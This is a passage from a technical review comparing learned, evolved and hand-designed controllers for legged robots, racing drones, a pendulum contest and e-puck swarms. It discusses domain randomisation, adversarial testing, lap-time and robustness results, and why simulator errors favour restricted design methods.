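Long and colleagues report that their real robot crossed stairs, slopes and slippery surfaces, and stayed up while people kicked it or pulled on its body and legs. They give no failure rates for the real robot. They also used an unusual method, described below, to choose the pushes in training, so these results do not show what the randomised physics achieved by itself.

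Engineers choose the ranges largely by judgement. Jakobi's rule was to estimate how wrong the simulator might be. *HuMBLE* (2026) chose its randomisations robot by robot, adding variable joint friction for the humanoid Atlas R1 because a linkage in its ankle tends to stick. *CoRe-MoE* (2026) kept its variations in mass, friction and commands small.

A range can only cover errors that someone has thought of. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) describes an attempt to avoid this limit by adding errors with no particular physical cause. At the start of each episode, the program gives a small neural network random weights. The network converts the robot's current state into extra torques at the joints, so the simulated robot behaves as though its physics were wrong in a way that stays consistent within an episode but changes between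 episodes. This resembles Jakobi's variation between trials.

Another option is to measure the robot after training. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) records a real robot's movements, uses them to correct a learned model of its dynamics, and continues training the controller inside that model. This is meant to adapt the controller to physical conditions outside the ranges used in the original training, which reduces the need to guess them all beforehand.

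### Why wide ranges can make a robot cautious

Making every range as wide as possible can cause problems, as a simple example shows. A robot accelerates by pushing back against the floor, and its foot slips if the push exceeds the friction coefficient times the robot's weight. Suppose the score is the push divided by the robot's weight, or zero if the foot slips, and the controller cannot tell one floor from another.

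If friction is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1, the best push is 0.5, which never slips. If the range widens to between 0.2 and 1, a push of 0.2 never slips and scores 0.2. A push of 0.5 slips on 37.5 per cent of floors but still averages 0.31, so the optimiser keeps the push at 0.5. The wider range does not change the behaviour, because higher scores on the other floors outweigh the failures on slippery ones.

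The engineer can prevent this by penalising slips. Deducting another 0.6 points for each slip lowers the best push to 0.2. But the robot then pushes that gently on every floor, even those with plenty of grip. A controller that could sense the grip and adjust its push would average 0.6 without slipping, which is a good reason to give controllers a memory of their recent movements.

Wide ranges can also affect how a robot moves. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues write in *HAC-LOCO* that methods that put robustness first often produce stiff, rapid movements that waste energy. *HuMBLE* trains its humanoids to imitate recorded human motion, and keeps the floor flat for the first half of the main training stage so that rough ground doesn't spoil the style. Long and colleagues found that training itself collapsed if the program drew forces of up to 100 newtons from the beginning, so for ordinary randomisation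 they raised the maximum gradually from zero.

### An adversary that learns to topple robots

Random testing may miss a dangerous combination of small disturbances. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) looked for such combinations by training a second neural network, the adversary, to make a walking robot fall.

Their main target was a controller for the quadruped ANYmal that had been part of the winning entry in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a robotics competition held in underground environments. It had trained under random noise and pushes, and it rarely failed in the field. Every fiftieth of a second, the adversary received the same information as the controller and could interfere in three ways:

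- It could change the speed that the robot was told to walk at, by up to 0.5 metres a second forwards or sideways and 0.5 radians a second in turning.
- It could falsify the robot's estimate of its own orientation by up to 3 degrees on each axis.
- In simulation, it could push on the feet with up to 15 newtons along each axis.

None of these could change by more than a tenth of its maximum in one step. Shi and colleagues trained the adversary with reinforcement learning, penalising it for every step the robot stayed up and giving it smaller rewards for tilting or shaking the body and overloading the joints. Early attacks jumped between extreme values, unlike real sensor errors, so the team added a penalty that made them smoother.

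False commands and orientation errors were enough to topple the robot on flat ground in simulation. The same attack made the real robot start to fall, and Shi and colleagues stopped it before it hit the floor. When they limited the orientation error to 2 degrees, both the simulated and the real robot stayed up. In ordinary walking on a flat indoor floor, the real robot's orientation estimate was at times wrong by almost 3 degrees. The errors in the attack were therefore realistic in size, but they were timed and combined with harmful commands to make the robot fall. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often such a sequence arises by chance.

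No adversary succeeded with commands, orientation errors or forces alone, but any two of them together were enough. On stairs, one adversary steered the robot to an edge and then made it fall.

The learned adversary outperformed random testing most clearly on a simpler controller that walked without vision. Four standard tests with random pushes of up to 100 newtons on each axis, including steady pushes and sudden impacts, caused no falls in 1,000 trials. The adversary, with the same maximum force, made the robot fall every time. Of 100 volunteers with a background in robotics, each given five minutes with a joystick, only three toppled the simulated robot. The quickest of them took 4 seconds on average, compared with 1.38 seconds for an adversary limited to five actions a second.

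That is about seven actions. Suppose a fall requires seven pushes in a row, each within the right quarter of all possible directions. Random pushes would achieve this about once in 16,000 attempts, so 1,000 attempts would have a 6 per cent chance of revealing the weakness. Training includes far more attempts, but, as with rare shoves, selection hardly acts against a weakness that so rarely causes a fall.

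Domain randomisation helped, but it did not protect against every disturbance in the training range. Shi and colleagues trained one controller with random forces of up to 100 newtons and another without them, then trained an adversary against each. The randomised controller withstood larger forces than the other, but a learned attack within the same 100-newton limit still made it fail. Random sampling favours controllers that handle conditions that come up often in training. It does little to select for controllers that can handle a rare sequence of ordinary disturbances, even when all of them are within the training range.

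### Retraining on the attacks

A learned attack can also be used in training. Shi and colleagues continued training the ANYmal controller, giving each simulated robot a 5 per cent chance of facing the adversary instead of random disturbances. They kept this chance low because an adversary that topples most robots could make the controller too cautious.

A new adversary, trained against the improved controller, then failed to topple it. The real robot withstood orientation errors of up to 5 degrees while an operator pushed it. It also kept its balance on a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, where the original controller had quickly lost it. The improvement barely affected the robot's control of its walking speed, as the average error changed by less than 0.01 metres a second on all four terrains tested.

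An adversary's failure to break a controller doesn't prove that the controller is safe, because the optimiser that trained the adversary may not have found the controller's weaknesses, or may have been given a poor objective. When Shi and colleagues rewarded an adversary only for lowering the walking controller's score, it made the robot walk badly but not fall. An adversary with a better objective could make it fall.

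Retraining may also fix only the weakness that the last attack used. In another experiment, the team trained a controller with random pushes that came mostly from in front or behind. An adversary soon learned to topple the robot by pushing it to the left. Retraining made the robot more resistant to those pushes, but the next adversary toppled it by pushing it to the right. The controller resisted pushes from both sides only after another round of training.

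### Limiting the cost of each push

Long and colleagues trained the adversary alongside the controller from the start. But the adversary may improve faster than the controller. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* notes that a powerful adversary is easier to learn than a stable controller on machines that are hard to stabilise, and that this mismatch can reduce robustness.

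H-infinity control, a method from classical control theory, suggests a way to keep the two in balance. It judges a controller by the largest ratio of error to disturbance, so a large error counts against the controller less if an equally large disturbance caused it. Long and colleagues adapted this to reinforcement learning. Let C be the cost at a given step, meaning the highest possible task reward minus the reward the robot actually earned for following its commands and keeping its posture. Let d be the force that the adversary applies. They require that, in the long run,

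average of (C − η‖d‖) < 0,

where ‖d‖ is the size of the force and η sets how much cost each newton may cause. With η = 0.01, forces averaging 50 newtons may cause an average cost of at most 0.5.

The adversary tries to maximise C − η‖d‖, so it does best with pushes that cause a lot of trouble for their size. The controller maximises its usual reward plus a term that rewards it for satisfying the constraint. The weight on that term rises when the controller violates the constraint and falls when it doesn't.

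A robot cannot satisfy the constraint at every instant, because even a good recovery begins with a stumble. Long and colleagues therefore use a looser condition for each step:

C(s) − η‖d(s)‖ < E[V(s) − V(s′)],

where s is the robot's present state, s′ is the next one and V is the predicted future cost. The robot may exceed its limit for a moment if it is moving to a state with better prospects. Adding up the right-hand side over many steps cancels every V except the first and the last. Because V is bounded, what remains becomes negligible when divided by the number of steps, and the long-run constraint follows.

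This proof offers a limited guarantee because it requires the condition to hold in every state the robot visits, whereas training only encourages it to hold on average. The proof also covers only the forces that one particular adversary applies. And the algorithm keeps resetting η towards the ratio of cost to force that it has just measured, so η reflects the controller's recent performance, not a standard the engineer chose beforehand.

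The measurements are more persuasive. Long and colleagues compared their full method with ordinary randomised pushes, and with versions that used only the adversary or only the constraint. They trained all four in simulation with forces of up to 100 newtons, then tested them walking at 1 metre a second on slopes, stairs and uneven blocks.

- Under random forces of up to 100 newtons, the full method kept to the commanded speed about as well as ordinary randomisation, and better on stairs. The version with an adversary but no constraint failed immediately.
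- Under pushes of 150 newtons for half a second, stronger than any in training, the full method recovered its speed better than the others, especially on stairs and blocks.
- When the team trained a fresh adversary against each finished controller, the other three controllers failed at the first attack. The full method withstood many.

The last comparison somewhat favours the full method, because the attackers came from the same process that produced its controller's training opponents. Long and colleagues present these results as graphs of walking speed, so it is hard to tell how much less often the robot would fall. They did count falls for a robot walking on its hind legs, and it fell fewer times with their method than with ordinary randomisation. Lee and Lee (2025), in *Robust Deterministic Policy Gradient for Disturbance Attenuation*, later applied the approach to four-rotor drones,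 training controllers by treating the H-infinity problem as a game between a controller and an opponent.

### Have hand-designed controllers faced the same tests?

Researchers have also attacked hand-designed controllers, but much less often. Shi and colleagues attacked an open-source MPC controller for a Unitree quadruped, using false commands and orientation errors within the same limits as for ANYmal, and made the robot fall in simulation. An explicit physical model evidently doesn't protect against this kind of attack. But the experiment doesn't show which kind of controller is more robust, because the robots were different and the team didn't report the smallest disturbance that made the Unitree robot fall.

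Other comparisons have used gentler tests. The project page for *Learning H-infinity Locomotion Control* has a video of the learned controller and the robot's built-in MPC on a greased surface, but no measurements. In *Learning Structured Locomotion References for Optimization-Based Whole-Body Control*, Banuş, Saranlı and Ankaralı (2026) tested a model-based controller in simulation on a fixed grid of disturbances. It stayed up in 50.35 per cent of cases on average, and in 77.29 per cent with a learned component that adjusted its footsteps and timing. The learned component had trained on disturbances from six directions, while the model-based controller had no such training. The fixed grid also did not search for either controller's weak points.

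For a linear model, control engineers can use algebra to calculate the largest ratio of error to disturbance over every possible disturbance, without searching for the worst one by trial and error. Doyle's counterexample is a similar calculation for errors in motor strength. Walking robots are harder to analyse because their equations change whenever a foot touches or leaves the ground. A calculation that treats the robot as linear around one posture cannot rule out a fall that begins with a missed step, so a hand-designed walking controller needs adversarial testing as much as a learned one does.

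## Which does better when both control the same robot?

In most published tests of both kinds of controller on one robot, the evolved or learned controller has withstood larger disturbances. But the researchers had usually developed that controller themselves, and either borrowed the hand-designed one or wrote it only for comparison. The results are weaker evidence for evolved or learned control if the hand-designed controllers were poor.

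### A leg half a turn out of place

Valsalam, Hiller and colleagues built a very simple four-legged robot (*Constructing Controllers for Physical Multilegged Robots using the ENSO Neuroevolution Approach*, 2012). Each leg is a single rod that a motor rotates at a slant, so the foot pushes on the ground for part of each turn. To trot, the robot must keep diagonally opposite legs in step.

The evolved controller has a small neural network for each leg. Each network reads the angles of all four legs and sets the speed of its own leg. Evolution took place in simulation, with 200 candidates over 500 generations. Fitness was the distance walked straight ahead in one minute. The simulated motors' speeds drifted at random, with a standard deviation of 20 per cent.

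The team also wrote a PID controller by hand. A fixed waveform sets each leg's target angle at each moment, and the controller speeds up or slows down the leg to match it. On the real robot, both controllers produced a steady trot.

The team then lowered the motors' maximum speed, as a weak battery would. With the PID controller, the legs fell out of step after a cut of 10 per cent, whereas the evolved controller kept them in step after a cut of 60 per cent by trotting more slowly. The waveform runs at a fixed pace, and the weakened motors could not keep up. Once every leg is behind, each one turns as fast as it can, and nothing coordinates them. The evolved networks respond to the legs' actual positions, so the whole gait slows down if the legs fall behind.

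In another test, one leg started half a turn out of place. The evolved controller corrected it in about two seconds. The PID controller took more than 30 seconds, during which the robot walked in a zigzag. Valsalam and Miikkulainen show this on video in *Evolving Controllers for Physical Multilegged Robots*.

A made-up example shows why it helps to adjust all the legs. Suppose the waveform turns each leg once every two seconds, and the motors can go 10 per cent faster. If only the misplaced leg adjusts, it gains 0.05 turns per second on the others and needs ten seconds to make up half a turn. If the other three also slow to half speed, it gains 0.3 turns per second and needs less than two seconds. The real PID controller took even longer because the leg repeatedly overshot. The overshooting may have been caused by the integral term winding up while the motor was at its limit, a fault control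 engineers know how to prevent.

The evolved networks were more robust because they took input from one another, unlike the PID controllers. A person could have linked the legs by hand, as the designers of Walknet and Archy did. The team had connected every network to every other before the first generation, so evolution did not have to discover the links. The experiment is therefore good evidence that linked legs are more robust than separately timed ones, but weak evidence that evolution designs better controllers than people do.

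When Valsalam and colleagues disabled one of the robot's legs, the controller evolved on four legs made the robot curve to one side, just as the PID controller did. The robot walked straight on three legs with a controller from a separate evolutionary run in which that leg was already disabled. Valsalam and colleagues also credit evolved controllers with greater robustness to the loss of a leg, but the original controller did not tolerate the fault. Evolution produced a replacement without anyone having to work out a three-legged gait, which is useful if a robot breaks down far from its engineers.

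### Racing drones

The model-based opponents were much stronger in Song, Romero and colleagues (2023), in *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing*. The task was to fly a four-rotor drone through a series of gates as fast as possible, and the team compared three controllers:

- Trajectory tracking calculates the fastest possible flight beforehand, which takes hours. MPC then tries to keep the drone at the planned position at every moment.
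- Contouring control plans only a path through space. Its MPC decides during the flight how fast to go, weighing progress along the path against distance from it.
- The reinforcement learning controller has no planned path. Its reward is progress towards the next gate, with penalties for crashing and for rotating fast.

Song and colleagues designed all three controllers using the same simple model of the drone. They tested the controllers from 50 starting positions in a simulator based on that model, then in a simulator with more realistic aerodynamics, and then on a real drone. The table shows average lap times and success rates.

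| Test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model | 4.92 s, 44% | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| Realistic model | 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Real drone | 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

When the two optimal control methods finished on the simple model, they were faster than the learned controller. But they often crashed even on that model, because the tests included a delay and random changes in thrust and drag. A time-optimal plan always uses all the available thrust, which leaves none for correcting errors. The real drone crashed immediately after launch when it used trajectory tracking.

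These baselines were strong. According to *Model Predictive Contouring Control for Time-Optimal Quadrotor Flight* (2021), contouring control had already beaten both standard MPC and a world-class human pilot. Romero, who had led its development, was also an author of the comparison, and an expert spent a long time tuning it at the track. Still, the success rates partly reflect a decision to fly at the limit. Earlier work had achieved a 100 per cent success rate with trajectory tracking by planning for less thrust than the drone could deliver, though the lap took 6.12 seconds. Contouring control, tuned more cautiously, had averaged 5.8 seconds, so an engineer who could accept those times would not have needed reinforcement learning.

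### A better optimiser or a better objective?

Song and colleagues then tried to find out why the learned controller had won. One possibility was that reinforcement learning is better at optimising. To test this, they trained a controller by reinforcement learning on the same objective that MPC uses for trajectory tracking, which is to minimise

Σ ‖x_k − x_ref,k‖_Q + ‖u_k − u_ref,k‖_R,

where x_k is the drone's state at step k, u_k is the command, x_ref,k and u_ref,k are the planned values, and Q and R weight the different errors. The learned controller followed the plan less closely than MPC did. With the realistic model, both controllers performed badly. Reinforcement learning was therefore no better than MPC at optimising the same objective.

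The team next used one reinforcement learning algorithm, without domain randomisation, to train two controllers. One learned to follow the planned trajectory and the other to make progress towards the gates. In the realistic simulator, the trajectory follower failed, while the other controller passed every gate and kept its lap times low. Song and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning had won the race because it "optimizes a better objective".

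The planned trajectory limits how a controller can respond. Suppose a gust leaves the drone a fifth of a second behind schedule just before a gate, when the plan has it already through the gate and turning. The tracking objective rewards getting back to the planned position quickly, even if the shortest way there cuts the corner and hits the frame. It gives no credit for passing through the gate, because the planner has already converted the gates into a list of positions and times. The gate objective lets the drone take any route from its current position and scores a late pass much higher than a crash.

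The trajectory specifies a method, and progress through the gates specifies an outcome. Progress is closer to what the user wants, although it isn't exactly lap time. The progress rewards for a lap add up to the same total whether the flight is fast or slow, and a faster flight scores higher only because the algorithm gives less weight to later rewards.

The choice of optimiser still matters because it restricts the choice of objective. MPC has to solve a new optimisation problem many times a second, so engineers give it a smooth objective and a short planning horizon. Reinforcement learning optimises before the flight and can use almost any score that a simulator can calculate. Song and colleagues could not have tested their MPC with the gate objective.

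A later model-based controller casts doubt on whether a planned path is such a handicap. In *MPCC++*, Krinner, Romero and colleagues (2024) improved contouring control by confining the drone to a virtual tunnel that narrows at each gate, so that avoiding the frame became a fixed constraint instead of something to trade against speed. They also corrected the drone model with real flight data and used an optimiser to tune the controller's settings for the shortest lap time. The new controller roughly matched the lap times of the best learned controller, with a 100 per cent success rate in simulation and on the real drone.

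The controller still follows a planned centre line, but the drone can leave that line as long as it stays in the tunnel. This suggests that separating planning from control hurts performance less when the plan leaves the controller some freedom. Part of the improvement may also have come from the flight data and automatic tuning, both of which the earlier contouring controller lacked. *Race to Recovery* (2026) still places reinforcement learning ahead overall in racing and drifting, and describes it as the strongest demonstrated approach for vehicles at the limit of handling.

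### Shoving walking robots

Comparisons on legged robots have been less careful. In *Reinforcement Learning for Versatile, Dynamic, and Robust Bipedal Locomotion Control*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2024) compared their learned walking controller with the manufacturer's model-based one on Cassie, a two-legged robot about the size of a person. With the learned controller, Cassie recovered from a sideways push that moved it at up to 0.5 metres a second by stepping back the other way. With the manufacturer's controller, it crashed after what Li and colleagues call "a similar lateral push". The manufacturer's controller also failed when someone pulled steadily on the robot, whereas the learned one let it walk along with the pull.

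Li and colleagues do not report how closely the two pushes matched, and they say systematic testing was beyond the scope of their work. The manufacturer's controller also made Cassie drift sideways before the push, and nobody had tuned its gains by hand to prevent this. With tuning, the controller might have resisted the push better. But having to retune a controller is itself a disadvantage, and the learned controller still followed commands about as accurately 492 days after its first test, with no adjustment for wear. The manufacturer's controller had one advantage, in that the robot stomped less.

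Li and colleagues blame the crash on the manufacturer's model, which leaves out external pushes. That can't be a full explanation, because cruise control holds a car's speed on a hill without a model of the slope. The team's tests of different learned controllers suggest another reason. On the real robot, controllers trained only to stand fell when a push tipped the body beyond its feet, even if their training had included pushes. A controller trained to walk as well as stand took a few steps and then stood still again, although its training had included no pushes.

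They found much the same in simulation. A steady forward force of 30 newtons toppled controllers trained to run at a single speed, even those trained with pushes, but a controller trained on many speeds and turns stayed up. For walking, training with pushes worked, and it kept the robot closer to its course than training on varied tasks did. For standing and running, only the controllers that had learned more movements recovered. The losing controllers in the other experiments also had few ways to respond, since the PID controller could not slow its waveform and the trajectory tracker could not change its plan.

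Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Natural and Robust Hexapod Locomotion over Complex Terrains via Motion Priors*, measured how large a disturbance each controller could withstand. They simulated a six-legged robot on flat ground and suddenly changed its sideways velocity once a second, by increasing amounts, until it fell.

| Controller | Largest change survived |
|---|---|
| Learned, with example movements to imitate | 0.803 m/s |
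| Learned from a teacher network that had extra information | 0.738 m/s |
| Learned together with an estimator of the body's motion | 0.463 m/s |
| Learned without extra information | 0.201 m/s |
| MPC | 0.112 m/s |

The best learned controller survived a change seven times as large as MPC could, and four times as large as the weakest learned controller could. The weakest learned controller beat MPC by less than a factor of two, so how the team trained a controller mattered more than whether it was learned. The best controller also relied partly on model-based methods, because it imitated movements that trajectory optimisation had produced.

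Liu and colleagues describe their MPC controller in one line, saying that it builds on an existing software package and adjusts step height, body height and gait. A calculation suggests that it performed far below what the robot could do. If the body's mass stays at height h and moves sideways at speed v, gravity will stop it before it passes over a foot that is at least v√(h/g) away on that side. If h is the robot's full height of 30 centimetres, the required distance is about 14 centimetres for the best controller and 2 centimetres for MPC. The feet of a six-legged robot this size are normally much more than 2 centimetres from its centre, so it should have survived a stronger push just by standing still. Walking is harder than standing because some of the feet are in the air, but such a low limit is probably due more to this particular controller than to MPC in general.

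The team also ran ten trials per controller on a real robot, on stairs up to 20 centimetres high and slopes up to 30 degrees. None of the controllers used vision. The best learned controller handled every type of terrain, while MPC and two of the other learned controllers struggled. These results are harder to dismiss than those from the simulated pushes, but the team used the same MPC controller in both tests.

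### When both sides get the same tuning

Researchers who develop a learned controller have much more reason to improve it than to improve the controller they compare it with. They may also lack the expertise or software to improve the other controller. According to *Whole-Body Model-Predictive Control of Legged Robots with MuJoCo* (2025), researchers in model-based control have generally preferred to write their own models and solvers, which makes it hard for anyone else to run a good version. The paper provides a simple open-source model-predictive controller and demonstrates it on real four-legged and humanoid robots.

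Researchers often compare a learned controller with the one that came with the robot. For example, *Real-World Humanoid Locomotion with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that a learned controller beat the manufacturer's on the humanoid Digit in three simulated settings. But a company may have designed its controller for goals that the test doesn't measure, such as low wear. *Revisiting Reward Design and Evaluation for Robust Humanoid Standing and Walking* (van Marum, Shrestha and colleagues, 2024) compared several controllers on a real Digit, using repeatable tests of command following, recovery from disturbances and energy use, and found trade-offs among the controllers.

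*Leveling the Playing Field* (Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues, 2025) examines comparisons between learned and hand-designed controllers for drones that follow a moving target. The usual hand-designed method is geometric control, in which one feedback rule calculates the acceleration needed to correct the drone's position and another tilts the drone to produce it. The paper surveys four earlier studies that compared a learned controller with this method. In all four, the researchers optimised the learned controller for the objective but not the geometric one.

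Some of the earlier geometric controllers also lacked an important term. Leaving gravity aside, the first rule sets the acceleration to

−K_p(p − p_d) − K_v(v − v_d) + a_d,

where p and v are the drone's position and velocity, p_d, v_d and a_d are the target's position, velocity and acceleration, and K_p and K_v are gains. Without a_d, the drone speeds up only after it has fallen behind. If the target accelerates steadily at 4 metres per second squared and K_p is 10, the drone settles 0.4 metres behind it. With a_d, it keeps up exactly, at least in theory. Researchers who leave out a_d and give the learned controller the target's future path are testing how useful that information is as well as which controller is better.

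Kunapuli and colleagues gave both controllers the same objective, the same practice flights and the same information about the path ahead. An optimiser set the geometric controller's eight gains. The table shows some of their simulation results. The maximum tracking score is 15.

| Test | Learned | Geometric |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking score, ordinary drone | 14.20 | 13.45 |
| Tracking score, drone with a fixed arm | 13.62 | 13.79 |
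| Tracking score, mass, inertia and thrust varied by 20% | 13.56 | 12.16 |
| Tracking score, realistic motors, designed for ideal ones | 2.94 | 12.71 |
| Tracking score, realistic motors, designed for them | 13.05 | 12.60 |
| Balls caught with 0.79 s to reach them | 65% | 30% |
| Balls caught with 1.99 s to reach them | 99% | 97% |

In ordinary tracking, the two controllers performed nearly equally well. The learned controller recovered faster from a bad start, which is why it caught more of the fast balls. The geometric controller was slower but brought its error down to zero, which the learned controller never quite did. The learned controller also did better on drones whose properties varied. Retuning the geometric controller on varied drones hardly helped, probably because it has only eight gains to adjust.

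The largest difference in the table favours the hand-designed controller. When training used ideal motors that responded instantly, the learned controller seems to have switched between extreme commands, which real motors cannot follow. Its score collapsed once the simulator included motor lag and thrust limits. Including realistic motors in training fixed this, but somebody had to know that they mattered. The geometric controller scored about the same whichever motors the optimiser used to tune it. Learned controllers are not always this brittle, since Song and colleagues' controller coped well with physics missing from its training model.

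An optimiser chose the geometric controller's gains, as it did the numbers in the AIBO gaits, so this was no longer a comparison between a person and an optimiser. Skilled human designers seldom take part in such comparisons, although they did in a study of robot swarms described in the next section.

Competitions reduce the tuning problem in another way, because each team tunes its own method and the organisers score the results. *Reinforcement Learning for Robust Athletic Intelligence* (Wiebe, Turcato and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 contest to swing a two-link pendulum upright and balance it using a motor at only one of its two joints. The organisers tested entries in simulation, then tested the best four on a real pendulum while applying random torques to both joints. All four finalists used reinforcement learning. This is better evidence than a win over a borrowed controller, though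 the result still depends on who chose to enter.

The robustness score in the simulation stage was the share of swing-ups that succeeded despite errors in the model, sensor noise, delays, weak motor response and random pushes. With the motor at the elbow, three finalists scored between 0.69 and 0.75. The fourth, MC-PILCO, which learns a model of the machine from data and trains its controller on that model, scored 0.24. Its team retrained it on recordings from the real pendulum for the hardware stage, where it proved very robust to the unknown disturbances despite its low simulation score.

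Model-based control is still used in the contest. For the fourth edition, in 2026, teams developed their controllers directly on the real machine without being told its physical parameters. *Real-Time Nonlinear MPC via Sequential Quadratic Programming with Structure-Exploiting ADMM* (2026) describes an entry that uses one model predictive controller for both swing-up and balancing.

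## What happens when hand-designed parts are combined by an optimiser?

A robot swarm has a goal for the whole group, such as gathering in a shelter, but each robot runs its own controller. There is no general method for working out each robot's rules from the group's goal, so people usually write a controller, watch it in simulation and revise it. An engineer can also write a few simple behaviours by hand and let an optimiser choose and connect them. *AutoMoDe-Chocolate* (Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues, 2015) compared this mixed approach with human designers and with evolved neural networks.

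### Four ways to program a swarm

The robots were e-pucks, which have two wheels and are about 7 centimetres across. An e-puck can sense light and nearby obstacles, tell whether the floor under it is black, grey or white, and detect the distance and direction of other e-pucks within 70 centimetres.

The team had written 12 modules for this robot. Six are behaviours: explore, stop, approach light, avoid light, approach other robots and avoid other robots. The other six are conditions for switching behaviour, based on the colour of the floor, the number of neighbours or a fixed probability. A controller can have up to four behaviours, with up to four conditions for leaving each one. For example, a robot might approach its neighbours until it reaches a black floor and then stop, with a 25 per cent chance each tenth of a second of moving off again. It would stay there for 0.4 seconds on average,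 or longer if the probability were lower.

The study compared four design methods:

- In free human design, a person wrote any program they liked, with access to the internet and their own earlier code.
- In constrained human design, a person connected the 12 modules and set their parameters.
- An automatic method called Vanilla assembled the same modules. It drew controllers at random, tested them in simulation from a series of starting positions, and dropped each one as soon as it was statistically worse than another.
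- EvoStick evolved the 50 weights of a neural network that linked the sensors directly to the wheels. In each generation it kept the best 20 of 100 networks and added 80 mutated copies.

Five doctoral students with about two years' experience in swarm robotics each devised a task, without knowing which methods the study would compare. Each student then solved one colleague's task by free design and another's with the modules. They had four hours per task and could test only in simulation. The automatic methods had 200,000 simulations per task, which took about two hours and twenty minutes on a computer cluster. Nobody adapted these methods to the tasks.

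In two of the tasks, the robots had to gather, either in a shelter with one open side or on a black circle. In another, they had to spread out as widely as possible while staying connected. In the last two, they had to cover either the arena while avoiding three black areas, or a white square and the edge of a black circle. The team ran each resulting controller ten times on 20 real robots, for two minutes each time.

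### Humans did better with less freedom

Over the five tasks, the constrained humans ranked first and Vanilla second. Both did significantly better than the evolved networks and the unconstrained humans. The students had expected to do best when they could write whatever they wanted.

The evolved networks and the constrained humans had the best results at spreading out while staying connected. But on the task with the square and the circle, four of the networks' ten runs failed completely, because no robot was on the square or none was on the edge of the circle.

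The reality gap affected the human designers too. The controllers they wrote freely did worse on the real robots than in simulation on several tasks, including both gathering tasks. Those written by the constrained designers generally lost less performance. People who revise a program until it works in the simulator are also selecting for a simulated score, so the program can come to depend on the simulator's errors.

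Vanilla and the constrained humans used the same modules, so Francesca and colleagues attributed Vanilla's lower rank to its search, which drew all its candidates at random at the start. They built a new version, Chocolate, that repeats the search several times and draws each new batch of candidates mostly from designs close to the previous batch's survivors. In a second set of trials on the same tasks, Chocolate significantly outperformed both Vanilla and the constrained humans.

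Chocolate's win is weaker evidence than the first comparison, because the team developed it after seeing the results on those five tasks. But they changed only the search algorithm and left it at its default settings, so they had little scope to tailor Chocolate to the tasks. The human designers were also a small group from one laboratory, and each person designed only one controller by each method.

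The time limit may explain part of the difference between the two groups of human designs. The unconstrained designers had four hours to write everything, including obstacle avoidance, while the other group started with modules that already worked. With four weeks, the unconstrained designers might have done better than the other group.

### The bias-variance account

Francesca and colleagues explain the ranking with an idea from statistics. Suppose a model fitted to a random sample of data predicts ŷ when the true value is y. Its expected squared error is

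E[(ŷ − y)²] = (E[ŷ] − y)² + Var(ŷ).

The first term is the square of the bias, which is the average error that remains when, for example, the model is too simple. The second is the variance, which measures how much the prediction changes from one sample to another. Restricting a model usually increases its bias and reduces its variance. On this account, the simulator is like the sample. A flexible design method can fit the simulator's quirks, while a restricted one can express fewer controllers that exploit them.

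A made-up example shows how a restriction can improve the real result. Suppose a controller's simulated score is T + Q, where T is its real quality and Q is the simulator's error. T and Q are independent and normally distributed across candidates, each with a mean of zero. T has a standard deviation of 1 for every kind of controller. Q has a standard deviation of 0.5 for controllers made from modules and 3 for neural networks, which can exploit more of the simulator's errors.

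The optimiser keeps the candidate with the highest T + Q. On average, T, the real part of the score, makes up Var(T)/(Var(T) + Var(Q)) of the winner's score, which is 80 per cent for the modules and 10 per cent for the networks.

| Candidates | Modules: simulated score | Modules: real quality | Networks: simulated score | Networks: real quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.9 | 0.5 |
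| 1,000 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 10.3 | 1.0 |

The best network looks much better than the modular design in simulation but performs much worse in reality. A wider search raises the modular design's real quality by 1.5 but the network's by only 0.5, which fits Chocolate's improvement over Vanilla. Repeating the simulations helped with walkers that had avoided a shove by luck, but it would not help here because the simulator makes the same error every time.

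The restriction is a disadvantage if it excludes good controllers. If it halved the spread of both T and Q, the best of 1,000 modular designs would have a real quality of 1.4, still better than the network's 1.0, but if it cut both spreads to a fifth, that quality would be only 0.6. Which method is better therefore depends on how many good designs the restriction removes and how wrong the simulator is.

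### Nine ways to evolve a network

EvoStick is a basic method, so a better form of evolution might have closed the gap. *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design* (Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues, 2021) tested nine ways of evolving neural networks, again on swarms of 20 e-pucks. The nine included EvoStick, methods with more sophisticated mutation, and NEAT, which evolves a network's wiring as well as its weights. For comparison, it also tested Chocolate and a random walk, in which each robot drives straight until it meets an obstacle and then turns by a random amount.

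Each design method had 200,000 simulations per run and produced ten controllers for each of five tasks. This is a better test of the methods than the earlier study, which had only one controller per method and task.

In simulation, the evolved networks generally performed about as well as Chocolate's controllers, and sometimes better. On the real robots, all nine methods did significantly worse than Chocolate and at most slightly better than the random walk, and the differences between the nine disappeared. All the methods had used simulated noise and random starting conditions, but these standard precautions did not prevent the drop in performance.

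The random walk performed almost the same in simulation and reality, and Chocolate lost much less performance than the networks did, so the simulator was not simply bad. But simulated robots slid past one another and along walls, whereas real ones tended to get stuck. Small differences between individual robots also broke up the orderly circular paths that some networks relied on.

Hasselmann and colleagues conclude that Chocolate did better because it searches a smaller set of possible controllers. The results support this, but the content of the modules may matter as much as their number. Every behaviour except stopping includes hand-written obstacle avoidance, which should keep the robots away from the collisions that the simulator modelled inaccurately. A set of 12 modules that steered robots by sliding them along walls would be just as restrictive, but would probably fail on the real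 robots.

The networks also provide little evidence that size alone matters. Some had a hidden layer and about seven times as many weights as the simplest ones, but they did no worse on the real robots. However, all the networks performed close to the level of the random walk, so there was little room to do worse. A better test would restrict the networks without adding any knowledge of the robot. Hasselmann and colleagues suggest early stopping, which ends the optimisation before it has fitted the finer details of the simulator, and cite earlier results in which it showed promise.

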